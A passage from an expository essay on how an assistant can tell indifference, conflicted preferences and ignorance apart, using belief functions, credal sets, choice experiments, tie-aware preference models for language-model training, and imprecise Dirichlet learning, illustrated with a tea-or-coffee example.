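*Toward a Dempster-Shafer theory of concepts* (Frittella, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2019) describes the rule as highlighting the points on which the evidence agrees and playing down the conflict. Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, showed that this can produce very bad results with an example about two doctors, adapted here to drinks. Suppose the receptionist puts 0.99 on {tea better} and 0.01 on {equal}, and the cook puts 0.99 on {coffee better} and 0.01 on {equal}. The conflict is 0.9999. "Equal" is the only answer that neither of them excludes, so after the division it has mass 1. The assistant becomes certain that the guest is indifferent, even though both people are almost sure that she has a favourite and disagree only about which. This is a serious mistake for an assistant meant to tell indifference from ignorance.

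Defenders of the rule reply that the masses were badly chosen. The receptionist gave "coffee better" a plausibility of 0, meaning it is impossible, and the cook did the same to "tea better". If both are right, only "equal" remains, and Bayes' theorem gives the same result when the reports enter as likelihoods in those proportions. The assistant should have allowed for the chance that its informants are wrong. A standard operation called discounting does this by moving a share of each report's mass to the whole set. With a discount of 10 per cent, the rule gives nearly balanced evidence, as it should, with about 0.47 on {tea better}, 0.47 on {coffee better}, 0.05 on all three and only 0.01 on {equal}.

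Discounting works when the agent has some idea how reliable its sources are, but an assistant on its first day may not. Ronald Yager proposed moving the conflict to the whole set instead. In the original example, this would leave 0.3 on {equal}, 0.2 on {tea better} and 0.5 on all three, so disagreement makes the assistant less sure of everything. But the result then depends on the order of the reports. If a third person is certain that the guest is indifferent, {equal} ends up with 0.8 when that report comes last and with 0.5 when the cook's comes last.

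Conflict can also be useful as a sign that someone has made a mistake. *A generic framework to include Belief functions in preference handling* proposes letting people say how certain they are of each preference they state, so that a program can measure and resolve the inconsistencies among their answers. An agent must do something like this when the conflict is total because, as Denœux and Shenoy note, Dempster's rule would then require dividing by zero and so gives no result.

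### From masses to a credal set

Every belief function corresponds to a credal set. Denœux (2019) explains in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* that each way of dividing every set's mass among its members gives one probability distribution, and these distributions together form the credal set. The belief in a claim is its lowest probability across the credal set, and its plausibility is the highest. Mass 1 on the set of all answers therefore corresponds to the vacuous credal set. For the earlier assistant that knew only that between 30 and 60 per cent of guests love tea, the masses are 0.3 on tea-lover, 0.4 on coffee-lover and 0.3 on the pair.

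Some credal sets can't be translated back into belief functions, so credal sets can express more kinds of partial knowledge. Suppose the assistant knows only that none of the three answers has a probability above one half. Each pair of answers then has a probability of at least one half, while any single answer could have a probability of zero. A belief function with these bounds would need a mass of 0.5 on each of the three pairs, but that adds up to 1.5 and the masses must sum to 1, so no such function exists.

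The two approaches also update differently. Suppose the assistant has mass 0.4 on {tea better} and 0.6 on {coffee better, equal}, and then learns that the guest isn't indifferent. Under Dempster's rule, the 0.6 moves wholly to {coffee better}, and the probability that she prefers tea is exactly 0.4. In the credal set, "coffee better" could have had any probability *x* from 0 to 0.6, so updating each distribution gives

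$$P(\text{tea better}\mid\text{not equal})=\frac{0.4}{0.4+x}$$

which ranges from 0.4 to 1.

Which answer is right depends on what the 0.6 meant. If it came from a log in which 60 per cent of guests didn't prefer tea, most of those guests may have been indifferent, and learning that this guest isn't indifferent excludes them. The wide interval is then correct, and the exact 0.4 has no basis. If the 0.6 is the chance that a garbled note about this guest reads "she doesn't prefer tea", learning that she isn't indifferent needn't change that chance, and Dempster's rule is right. Denœux and Shenoy conclude that the credal-set interpretation is incompatible with Dempster's rule. An assistant that keeps both logs and notes would have to record which source each mass came from.

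### Belief functions applied to preference data

Masson and colleagues built a working system on their pairwise masses. It must work pair by pair because eight options already allow 431,723,379 partial orders. The system combines the masses for all pairs by Dempster's rule, then searches for the most plausible ranking that contains no cycles. The masses don't conflict when combined, since each mass function concerns a different pair.

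They tested it on eight data sets in which the program had to rank labels for each item, training 11 classifiers for each pair of labels on resampled data. Their method was about as accurate as an earlier one that also leaves doubtful pairs unranked when it ranked nearly every pair, and usually more accurate when it left more pairs unranked. The earlier method sometimes found no consistent ranking, for up to about 6.6 per cent of items in one data set, whereas theirs always found one.

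In this test, a classifier voted "incomparable" when its probability that one label ranked above the other was close to 0.5, although the true rankings were complete. The votes therefore recorded the classifier's uncertainty, even though the option was meant for pairs that have no true order. The second task, choosing which of several labels apply to an item, used "incomparable" for pairs of labels that both apply or both don't. On that task, the method came first on three of four measures in one data set, but between eighth and tenth in another.

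Zhang and colleagues used their four answers to group people with similar tastes. If two sources agree about a pair of options, all the mass goes to their shared answer. If they disagree, the whole set gets a share proportional to the distance between their complete rankings, and the two answers split the rest. On 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, which had no uncertainty, the method grouped people about as well as an ordinary count of disagreements did. The method did better when the preferences were imperfect. But if two sources disagree about tea and coffee and almost nothing else, nearly all the mass is split evenly between their two answers, which looks like good evidence for even odds.

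Zhang, Bouadi and Martin had earlier used belief functions to merge a group's preferences, in *Preference fusion and Condorcet's Paradox under uncertainty* (2017). They designed their method to avoid cycles, in which a group prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. Methods like these need a measure of the distance between two people's preferences. The usual measure for belief functions puts someone who prefers tea to coffee as far from someone who is indifferent as from someone who prefers coffee. *A distance for evidential preferences with application to group decision making* introduces a measure that distinguishes these two distances, and reports better group decisions with it.

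### Acting on a belief function

An assistant still has to turn its masses into a drink. Philippe Smets proposed keeping beliefs as masses and converting them to ordinary probabilities only when the agent has to act. His pignistic transform, named after the Latin word for a wager, divides the mass of each set equally among its members:

$$BetP(x)=\sum_{A\ni x}\frac{m(A)}{|A|}$$

For the unknown guest, each of the three answers gets 1/3. Tea then has an expected utility of 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.5, as does coffee, and water still has 0.4. These values are the same as for the indifferent guest and the balanced one, so the assistant pours tea or coffee for all three. Although it recorded its ignorance correctly, it acts as if it knew from a log that a third of guests give each answer.

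Smets argued in defence that an agent that bets without probabilities can accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. His approach does preserve the distinction for learning, although a single distribution can do this too. If the cook's report about tea arrives, the betting probability for "tea better" rises from 1/3 to 2/3 for the ignorant assistant, but only to 1/2 for an assistant with the log.

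The transform also brings back the problem with the principle of indifference. If the assistant splits "coffee better" into "espresso better" and "filter coffee better", each of the four answers gets 1/4. Coffee's expected utility then rises to 0.625 if the assistant can serve the right kind, and tea's falls to 0.375, which is below water's. Smets said that the agent must choose a list of possibilities before betting, but Denœux points out that it often has no clear basis for choosing one.

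Denœux and Shenoy adapt von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms to belief functions and drop completeness, which gives each action an interval of utility. To find the interval for a completely unknown prospect, the agent compares it with gambles that have a known chance of the best outcome and otherwise give the worst. Suppose it prefers the unknown prospect when that chance is 0.2 or less, prefers the gamble when it is 0.3 or more, and can't decide in between. The unknown prospect then has the interval from 0.2 to 0.3. An action's interval is the average of the intervals for its possible sets of outcomes, weighted by mass. One action is at least as good as another if both ends of its interval are at least as high as the other's. If one interval lies strictly inside the other, the actions are incomparable.

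With these figures, the assistant's ignorance changes which drink it serves. For the unknown guest, tea and coffee each get the interval from 0.2 to 0.3, so the assistant serves water, which is worth 0.4. This result depends on the assistant's attitude to the unknown. An interval from 0.35 to 0.5 would leave water incomparable with tea, and one from 0.6 to 0.7 would favour tea or coffee. It is not obvious whether the assistant should use the guest's attitude or the designer's. Finding out that attitude can also take many questions. With four possible outcomes, as in the drinks example, the general theory needs 24 numbers. Assuming that only the best and worst outcomes in a set matter reduces this to 14, and assuming the same attitude towards every set reduces it to 4.

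The biscuit gives a different result here than with the vacuous credal set. Tea and coffee have identical intervals for the unknown guest, so by Denœux and Shenoy's definition the assistant is indifferent between them. Adding a biscuit worth 0.1 to the tea raises its interval to between 0.3 and 0.4, so the assistant chooses the tea, just as it would in a real tie. This happens because the theory compares actions only by their possible outcomes, without using the fact that tea is the right drink exactly when coffee is the wrong one. An assistant that uses the theory will treat the unknown guest differently from an indifferent one when water is on offer, but not when the choice is between tea and coffee.

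## Can people's choices show whether they are indifferent?

An assistant can use a credal set or a belief function to distinguish an indifferent guest, a torn guest and an unknown guest, but only if it has evidence that bears on the difference. Its evidence is usually a record of what people chose. Suppose one guest has visited a hundred times, and each time the assistant asked "tea or coffee?" and accepted no other answer. She chose tea 50 times and coffee 50 times.

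An indifferent guest could leave this record by naming whichever drink came to mind. So could a guest who is torn between sleeping well and staying awake and decides differently on different days, or a moody guest who clearly wants tea on some days and coffee on others. If the assistant can predict the picks no better than fair coin tosses in all three cases, any particular sequence of 100 picks has a probability of 1 in 2^100 in each case. By Bayes' theorem, the record then leaves the odds between the three explanations unchanged, and so would another hundred visits. But the assistant should treat the guests differently, asking the moody one every day, never bothering the indifferent one, and letting the torn one see both drinks.

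A person may also care about the whole pattern of decisions, as Flanigan and Si (2026) point out in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. Their main example is someone who wants an automated rule not to harm protected groups disproportionately, so what she wants in one case depends on what the rule does in all the others. Similarly, if a guest wants about as much tea as coffee over a month, what she wants when the assistant asks about a single cup depends on the other cups. Flanigan and Si prove that the strongest wishes of this kind cannot be detected from answers to separate comparisons, even if the learner knows in advance that such wishes may exist.

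### Swapping in a third drink

In *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, Eliaz and Ok (2006) proposed a way to tell indifference from indecision. They start from a richer record, which lists every option a person would accept from each menu. If she would accept either drink from a menu of tea and coffee, she values them equally or can't compare them.

The next step relies on options of equal value being interchangeable. If tea and coffee are equally good for her, she would turn down the same options in favour of each, and she would prefer the same options to each. So the analyst replaces tea with coffee in other menus and looks for a change in what she accepts. A single change shows that she isn't indifferent. If no menu produces a change, the analyst counts the pair as a tie.

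The inference requires her choices to be somewhat consistent. Suppose reheated tea is on a menu, and for each option she accepts from that menu, she accepts reheated tea from some menu that contains that option. Eliaz and Ok require that she then accept reheated tea from the original menu too. They prove that choices which meet this condition always fit a preference, possibly an incomplete one, under which she accepts every option that nothing else on the menu beats.

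For example, suppose the torn guest still scores fresh tea 1 for sleep and 0 for wakefulness, and coffee 0 for sleep and 1 for wakefulness. Reheated tea scores 0.8 for sleep and 0 for wakefulness. The indifferent guest values fresh tea and coffee at 0.5 each and reheated tea at 0.4.

| Menu | Indifferent guest accepts | Torn guest accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh tea, coffee | Both | Both |
| Fresh tea, reheated tea | Fresh tea | Fresh tea |
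| Coffee, reheated tea | Coffee | Both |

The torn guest never takes reheated tea when she could have fresh, but she might still choose it over coffee because it lets her sleep. An assistant that had put mass on {equal, incomparable} after she shrugged can now move it to {incomparable}. Tea with a biscuit would work as well as reheated tea here, so the sweetening test is a special case of this one.

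The test needs a third drink that is clearly better or worse than either tea or coffee, but not clearly better or worse than the other. Water scores 0.4 on both of the torn guest's scales, so it is neither clearly better nor clearly worse than either one. She therefore accepts everything on any menu of tea, coffee and water, just as someone indifferent among all three would, and the test wrongly indicates a tie.

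The test can also go wrong in the opposite direction. Benavoli and colleagues warn about a person who has a single scale but can't tell nearly equal options apart. Suppose she misses differences of up to 0.1 and values tea at 0.50, coffee at 0.58 and cocoa at 0.65. She accepts both tea and coffee, and both coffee and cocoa, but she turns down tea when cocoa is on offer. Replacing tea with coffee changes her choice against cocoa, so the test calls tea and coffee incomparable, although coffee is slightly higher on her single scale. Larger improvements would distinguish her from the torn guest. Adding anything worth more than 0.2 to the tea always settles her choice, whereas the torn guest would need an improvement worth more than 1.

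Changing moods are a problem if the assistant has only forced picks and counts as acceptable any drink the guest has ever picked. The moody guest would pick even reheated tea over coffee on her tea days, and coffee over reheated tea on her coffee days, but she always prefers fresh tea to reheated. Over many visits, her column in the table would therefore match the torn guest's. The assistant can tell the two guests apart by letting each accept both drinks on the same day, because the moody guest will take only one.

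### Putting off the choice

Other tests let people delay choosing. An indifferent person has no reason to pay for a delay, since she would be happy with either option, but a torn person may pay a little to avoid committing herself. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) compared people who had to choose from every menu with people who could defer at a small cost.

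The people who could defer chose more consistently. Most of those who deferred departed from utility maximisation mainly by deferring, and seldom contradicted themselves when they did choose. For most of them, utility maximisation fitted less well than a model of incomplete preferences, in which a person chooses only when some option is at least as good as everything else on the menu, and otherwise defers.

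There was also some evidence that the forced group grew more consistent during the experiment without receiving new information, as if people were working out their own tastes by answering. To that extent, they hesitated early on because they didn't yet know their own preferences, and more time would resolve this. An assistant that took one deferral as proof that two options are incomparable would stop asking too soon.

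Letting a person defer her choice doesn't by itself reveal indifference either. If she picks tea without waiting, she may prefer it or may be equally happy with the alternative. To tell which, the experimenter has to let her select more than one option.

### An experiment with gift cards

Gerasimou (2026), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, combined the two ideas. In a laboratory experiment with 282 people, half had to select at least one item from every menu, and the other half could also defer at a small expected cost. Everyone could select several items at once. The items were six pairs of £10 gift cards for places such as supermarkets, coffee shops and a bookshop, and each person saw 50 menus of two, three or four pairs.

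The payments gave people a reason to answer truthfully. At the end, a computer drew one menu for each person. Anyone who had selected some but not all of its items picked one item from the menu to take home. In the forced group, they also kept £2.40 if they had selected that item earlier and £1.20 if they hadn't. Anyone who had selected everything got a random item and kept the £2.40. Selecting everything was therefore harmless for someone who valued all the items equally, but someone with a favourite risked going home with something worse. Those who had deferred on that menu now had to choose an item and paid the small charge for waiting.

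Gerasimou compared each person's 50 decisions with three models. Under utility maximisation, she selects everything that ties for best. Under "undominated choice", her preferences may have gaps, and she selects every item that nothing else on the menu beats. Selecting two items may then mean a tie or a conflict, and only her choices from other menus can show which. Under "dominant choice", her preferences may also have gaps, but she defers unless some item is at least as good as all the others, so selecting two items means a tie and deferring means a conflict.

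The choices of about 55 per cent of the participants fitted one or another of these models well. Utility maximisation was the best fit for 33 per cent, and one of the two models with incomplete preferences was the best fit for 22 per cent. Most of the preferences Gerasimou recovered contained ties between different items. Many of the incomplete ones contained both ties and conflicts, separated in the way the models predict, and this was the first experiment to document that separation.

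An earlier draft, *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (2021), excludes nine people who always deferred or always selected everything. That leaves 138 people in the forced group, who couldn't defer, and 135 in the free group, who could. About half of the free group deferred at least once. They deferred on roughly 12 per cent of the two-item menus, even though they often had to scroll to the bottom of the list to find the button. The forced group selected everything on 8.5 per cent of menus and the free group on 6.9 per cent, which suggests that some people who couldn't decide selected everything because they couldn't defer. A forced menu can therefore make an undecided person look indifferent, even when it allows several selections.

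The shares depend on how many departures from a model an analyst will allow. *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021), another early version that covers only the forced group, reports how many of each person's 50 choices had to be removed before the rest fitted utility maximisation. Only 4 per cent of people fitted without any removals, compared with 34 per cent with up to five, 50 per cent with up to ten and 72 per cent with up to fifteen. Simulated people who chose at random needed at least 25 removals, so the real people were clearly not choosing at random, but a model can still get many choices wrong for someone it is said to explain well. About 45 per cent of people in the full experiment fitted none of the three models well. An assistant will rarely get 50 paid decisions about six similar goods from one person, but it can at least ask questions in the same form and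 allow "either" and "not now" as answers.

### Why a torn person looks careless

Much of the preference data used to train language models comes from annotators who see two answers to a prompt and have to say which is better. Benavoli and colleagues work out what data a learner gets when the annotator is rational but can't compare the two answers.

They give her two utility functions, *u*₁ and *u*₂. When someone forces her to choose, she combines them as *wu*₁ + (1 − *w*)*u*₂ and picks the option with the higher total. The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1, and because she has no settled rate of exchange, it varies from one choice to the next. Benavoli and colleagues draw it from a beta distribution, a standard distribution on that interval, with mean *t* and a strength *s*. The larger *s* is, the less *w* varies. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the advantages of option *x* over option *y* on the two functions,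 they prove that for large *s* she picks *x* with a probability of approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{t\Delta_1+(1-t)\Delta_2}{\tau\,|\Delta_1-\Delta_2|}\right),\qquad \tau^2=\frac{t(1-t)}{s}$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability and turns 0 into one half. The standard model of a person who has a single utility function and makes random errors has the same form, with the difference in utility on top and the size of the errors below. A learner that assumes one utility function will therefore conclude that she has a clear ranking and applies it carelessly.

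For the torn guest choosing between tea and coffee, Δ₁ is 1 and Δ₂ is −1. If *t* is one half, the top of the fraction is 0 and she picks each drink half the time, which gives the record of 50 teas and 50 coffees. If she leans slightly towards sleep, with *t* = 0.55 and *s* = 100, she picks tea about 84 per cent of the time. A careless guest with a single scale that puts tea at 0.55, coffee at 0.45 and reheated tea at 0.44 also picks tea about 84 per cent of the time, if her errors are the right size.

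| Choice | Torn guest | Careless guest |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh tea over coffee | 84% | 84% |
| Coffee over reheated tea | 54% | 54% |
| Fresh tea over reheated tea | 100% | 87% |

The two guests choose almost identically on two of the three menus. On the other, the torn guest never picks reheated tea over fresh, because fresh tea is at least as good on both of her scales, whatever weight each scale gets. The careless guest picks reheated tea about one time in eight. Benavoli and colleagues note that the torn person's apparent errors are larger when her two utility functions conflict. Forced choices can therefore contain evidence of conflict, but a learner will find it only if the data include suitable third options and its model allows the size of the errors to differ between pairs. The standard model for pairwise data uses one error size for every pair.

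Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the usual way of aligning AI with human values is "flawed from the start", because annotators can't say that two answers are incomparable. They also show that this mistake affects whether a robot will defer to the person. How serious the mistake is depends on how many inconsistent answers come from real conflict, and the evidence on that is mixed. Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* reports an experiment designed to separate the explanations for why people mix their choices between options. It found that plain randomness in choice accounts for most of the mixing and incomplete preferences for only a small part. If annotators are similar, the standard model, which treats inconsistent answers as errors, is right most of the time. Gerasimou's 22 per cent is a share of people, not of choices, so both findings can hold.

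Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, consider two other reasons why someone might give different answers to the same question. They showed people the same 15 menus of lotteries repeatedly, with no feedback. Participants who were learning to follow strict preferences should become more consistent over time, while those who were indifferent could keep switching between the same options without contradicting themselves.

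### Learning two utility functions at once

If a person has two utility functions and may keep more than one option, a learner can try to recover both functions from the person's choices. Benavoli and colleagues' robot did this with 100 choices. Each record lists a menu and the options the person kept from it. When the menu has two options and the person keeps only one, that option is better on both functions. If the person keeps both, each option is better on one function. The robot starts with a Gaussian process for each function and rules out every pair of functions that contradicts a record.

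In the simulation, the options were points on a line from 1 to 9, each scored on two functions. When offered 2.8 and 6.8, the simulated person kept only 6.8, which scored higher on both functions (9.47 and 3.05, against 7.25 and 1.79). When offered 5.2 and 6.8, she kept both, because 5.2 scored slightly lower than 6.8 on the first function (9.1) and much higher on the second (8.88). The 100 menus used 60 randomly sampled points.

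This test was easy because the simulated person made no errors and followed the rule the robot assumed, and the robot knew there were two functions. Benavoli and colleagues give a version of the rule that tolerates errors, but real annotators may also have one or three considerations in mind rather than two.

The method also assumes that no two options have exactly the same value on either function. This makes the mathematics easier, but it means that keeping both options always counts as a conflict. The robot would treat an indifferent guest who keeps tea and coffee as someone for whom tea is better in one way and coffee in another. Her other choices would partly correct this. She turns down reheated tea whether the alternative is fresh tea or coffee, so the robot would have to rank fresh tea and coffee above it on both functions. If, on each function, every other drink also ranked either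 above both fresh tea and coffee or below both, the supposed conflict would affect only the choice between tea and coffee.

### Ties in preference data for language models

The usual statistical model for comparing answers, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, gives each answer a positive score and makes its chance of winning a comparison its share of the two scores. It leaves no room for a tie. Roger Davidson added one in 1970. If the two answers have scores *a* and *b*, the probability of a tie in his model is

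$$P(\text{tie})=\frac{\kappa\sqrt{ab}}{a+b+\kappa\sqrt{ab}}$$

where κ sets how common ties are in general. With κ = 1, an annotator calls a tie a third of the time when the scores are equal, 23 per cent of the time when one is nine times the other, and 9 per cent when it is a hundred times the other. A reported tie is therefore evidence that the scores are close, and training pulls them together. According to Flanigan and Si, Liu and colleagues applied extensions of this kind to language models in 2024 and found that ignoring ties makes learning worse.

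Giving two tied answers similar scores is right when the annotator thinks they are equally good. Suppose instead that one answer to a worried patient is frank and the other is gentle, and the annotator presses "tie" because she can't weigh frankness against kindness. The model gives these answers similar scores too. If someone then corrects a typo in the frank answer, its score rises slightly and the model ranks it first, although she still can't decide between them.

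Flanigan and Si distinguish conflict from indifference by modeling a person as having several "priorities", each with its own complete ranking. She is in conflict when strong priorities support opposite answers, as when a runaway trolley will hit either her mother or a thousand strangers. She is indifferent when none of her priorities gives much support to either answer, as when the trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. They prove that the Bradley–Terry model and related models are the special case in which this structure reduces to a single difference in score plus noise.

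They then simulated people whose priorities each concerned one feature of a case, such as the number of people saved, and a learner that chose the most informative questions it could. When the simulated people were undecided but had to answer, they followed one feature alone, leaned towards one side or chose at random. The learner's assumptions about their behaviour were then wrong, and it did much worse on some measures and slightly worse on others. When they could report indecision, it needed considerably fewer questions. This makes sense because "I can't decide" shows the point where a person's answer would change, while a forced answer shows only which side of that point she is on.

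A single button for all kinds of indecision sped up learning in these simulations, so developers who want to keep the annotators' task simple can still benefit from adding one. But a learner that has to tell a tie from a conflict needs either two buttons, such as "equally good" and "can't compare", or follow-up comparisons with slightly improved answers. Two buttons take less work, but they rely on annotators knowing whether they are indifferent or conflicted, and people in the forced group in the experiment by Costa-Gomes and colleagues may have been working that out as they chose.

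Pooling many annotators' answers can also hide whether they are indifferent. If fifty annotators firmly prefer the frank answer and fifty firmly prefer the gentle one, the pooled record is the same as it would be for one torn person asked a hundred times, or for a hundred people who don't care. A developer could distinguish firm disagreement from the other two cases by keeping each annotator's answers separate and asking some of them the same question twice, but can't do so later if only the totals were stored.

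## Can an agent that starts with no opinion learn what a person wants?

Even a good record of choices helps an agent only if the record can change its belief. Suppose the assistant starts with the vacuous credal set, so that *p*, the probability that today's guest is a tea-lover, can be anything from 0 to 1. It also knows that guests absent-mindedly name the wrong drink one time in ten. The guest asks for tea. A tea-lover does this with probability 0.9 and a coffee-lover with probability 0.1, so Bayes' theorem moves each distribution in the set from *p* to

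$$p'=\frac{0.9\,p}{0.9\,p+0.1\,(1-p)}$$

This takes 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9, but 0 stays at 0 and 1 stays at 1. Because the formula is continuous, the new values cover everything in between, so the interval is still [0, 1]. Leaving out 0 and 1 wouldn't help, because a distribution that started at 0.001 is now at about 0.009, and others started even lower. Fifty more requests for tea would leave the interval just as wide.

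The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this argument for any two hypotheses and traces the problem, which philosophers now call belief inertia, back at least to Isaac Levi in 1980. The problem arises only if both kinds of guest might do what the assistant observes. If coffee-lovers never asked for tea, a single request for tea would rule out the distribution with *p* = 0, which gave the request no chance, and raise *p* to 1 in every other distribution.

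### Learning from earlier guests

The standard way out is Peter Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, which learns from counts. Suppose the log records the drink that each earlier guest really preferred, and *n*<sub>T</sub> of the *n* guests were tea-lovers. The probability that the next guest is a tea-lover then lies in the range

$$\frac{n_T}{n+s}\;\le\;p\;\le\;\frac{n_T+s}{n+s}$$

where *s* is a fixed number that someone has to choose. One can think of *s* as a number of imaginary guests added to the log, a reading that *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) gives for starting distributions of this kind. The lower end treats all the imaginary guests as coffee-lovers and the upper end treats them all as tea-lovers.

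The formula comes from a credal set over θ, the unknown share of tea-lovers among all guests. The set contains every beta distribution with strength *s* and a mean *t* between 0 and 1. Updating each distribution on the log gives the estimate (*n*<sub>T</sub> + *st*)/(*n* + *s*) for *p*. The lower end is the limit as *t* approaches 0, and the upper end is the limit as *t* approaches 1. Dirichlet distributions extend beta distributions to more than two answers.

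| Log | Range for *p* with *s* = 2 | Range for *p* with *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No guests | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 5 tea-lovers in 10 | [0.417, 0.583] | [0.455, 0.545] |
| 50 tea-lovers in 100 | [0.490, 0.510] | [0.495, 0.505] |
| No tea-lovers in 10 | [0, 0.167] | [0, 0.091] |

A single probability of 0.5 would fit each of the first three rows, whereas the model's range distinguishes no evidence from balanced evidence and shows how much balanced evidence there is. This difference affects the choice of drink. With *s* = 2 and an evenly split log, the lower end of the range rises above 0.4 once the log has more than eight guests. Tea and coffee then both have a higher expected utility than water at every value in the range.

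The range for tea is the same whether the assistant counts espresso and filter coffee as one answer or two, because the formula doesn't include the number of possible answers. Bradley (2022) points out in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* that no single distribution can be insensitive to such relabelling in general.

Walley's set is a near-ignorance prior, which means that an assistant using it starts with no opinion about the next guest's taste but does have some opinions about θ. With *s* = 2, for example, the assistant assigns a probability of at most one third to the next two guests having different tastes, although the probability would be one half if it knew that guests were evenly split. The assistant can learn only because it starts with opinions of this sort.

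The log doesn't determine *s*. Walley suggested a value no greater than 2, according to *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022). Another common approach is to require that one observation halve the width of the range, which here means *s* = 1. *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test on the probability* (2014) describes this approach and acknowledges that it is subjective. Small values can make an agent too confident that something rare won't happen. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), which studies machinery where one cause can make several parts fail together, finds that setting *s* = 2 makes the model learn too fast about kinds of failure that haven't yet occurred. An assistant would have the same trouble with unusual wishes. If none of 100 guests had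 asked for a drink without nuts, a model with *s* = 2 would put the chance that the next guest needs one below 2 per cent.

### When tastes are hidden

The log in that example records what guests really prefer, but an assistant sees only what they ask for. A theorem in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) shows that this difference is enough to stop the imprecise Dirichlet model from learning.

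Piatti and colleagues study a setting with a hidden answer, such as a guest's taste, and a visible signal, such as her request, with known probabilities linking the two. The agent tries to estimate some continuous function of θ. Under its near-ignorance prior, the function's lower and upper expectations are the function's smallest and largest possible values. Piatti and colleagues prove that if the probability of the observed record is continuous in θ and greater than zero for every θ, observing the record does not change either expectation.

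If guests err one time in ten, a request for coffee has probability 0.9 − 0.8θ, which is always between 0.1 and 0.9. Any record therefore has a positive probability at every θ, so the condition holds. If a hundred guests in a row ask for coffee, the upper end of the range for *p* should fall, but it stays at 1 for the reason given in the proof.

Since the upper expectation of θ is 1 at the start, the credal set contains distributions with means as close to 1 as anyone likes. If such a mean is 1 − η, the probability that θ is below 1 − δ can be at most η/δ, so these distributions put nearly all their weight close to θ = 1. Let *c* be the smallest probability of the record for any θ between 1 − δ and 1, and let *L* be its largest probability anywhere. After the record, the odds that θ is below 1 − δ are at most

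$$\frac{L}{c}\cdot\frac{\eta/\delta}{1-\eta/\delta}$$

The record fixes *L*/*c*, but the set always contains distributions with a smaller η, so some members keep almost all their weight near θ = 1. For a hundred coffees, *L*/*c* is 9<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>95</sup>. A distribution that initially gave shares below 0.99 a probability below 10<sup>−97</sup> still gives at least 97 per cent to shares above 0.99. By the same argument at θ = 0, the lower end stays at 0.

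If guests never erred, a request for coffee would have probability 1 − θ, which is zero at θ = 1. Then *c* would be zero and the argument would fail, which is why the model can learn from a log of true preferences. Piatti and colleagues show that, in the imprecise Dirichlet model, the upper probability that the next guest is a tea-lover falls below 1 only if the assistant has seen something no tea-lover would do. The lower probability rises above 0 only if it has seen something only a tea-lover would do.

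The error rate makes no difference as long as it isn't zero. After one request for tea, the model with *s* = 2 gives a range from 1/3 to 1 if guests never err, and from 0 to 1 if they err one time in a million. The change would hardly affect an agent with a single distribution. If it started with every share equally likely, it would put *p* at 0.667 if guests never err and at 0.633 even if they err one time in ten.

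People's preferences fit this setting well, because people misread, hurry and change their minds. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) notes that programs that learn from human feedback are usually designed for a teacher who chooses perfectly or with random noise, and that real people routinely fall short of this. The usual model of noisy choice, known as Boltzmann rationality, makes better options more likely but gives every option some chance, which prevents a near-ignorant agent from learning at all. For an ordinary learner, however, it is one of the more helpful assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning to choose well. If the learner knows only that her average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, in general it can recover only her favourite action in each situation. If she is Boltzmann-rational, it can also bound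 its errors about the rest of her preferences, because the noise in her choices shows how much she likes her second and third choices.

Piatti and colleagues try three ways for the assistant to predict requests and ignore tastes. First, it can use the fact that the chance of a request for tea must lie between 0.1 and 0.9, but then its range for the next request stays at [0.1, 0.9]. Second, it can apply Walley's formula to requests and then correct for errors, but this can produce impossible probabilities. Ten teas in ten requests give a range from 0.833 to 1 for the next request, and the correction, subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 0.8, turns the upper end into 1.125. Third, it can treat requests as if they were tastes. People who use the model generally do this, and Piatti and colleagues acknowledge that it has given useful results in several applications, although they can't justify it.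 For drinks the harm would be small, since a house full of tea-lovers would appear to be about 90 per cent tea-lovers. But an assistant that does this no longer starts from ignorance about tastes, because it assumes that guests never make mistakes.

### Choosing a limit

Piatti and colleagues attribute the failure to learn to distributions that put almost all their probability on one answer from the start. Their early experiments indicated that learning becomes possible once the set excludes these distributions, however narrow the excluded margin. For today's guest, the assistant could start with *p* in [0.01, 0.99] instead of [0, 1]. Each request for tea multiplies the odds that she is a tea-lover by 9, so five requests multiply them by 59,049. At the lower end of the interval, the odds go from 1 to 99 to about 596 to 1, which raises the probability from 0.01 to about 0.998.

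| Lowest starting value of *p* | Lower end after five teas | Teas needed to lift it above 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.998 | 2 |
| 0.0001 | 0.855 | 5 |
| 0.000001 | 0.056 | 7 |
| 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

Someone had to choose the limit of 0.01, and nothing the assistant knows about the guest supports it over 0.0001. After two requests for tea, tea's lower expectation would still be below water's with a limit of 0.0001, but not with 0.01. A smaller, more cautious limit does little harm when the assistant can easily observe more requests, since making the limit a hundred times smaller takes only about two more requests to offset. The choice of limit matters most when the assistant has seen only one or two requests, which is also when a credal set differs most from a single distribution.

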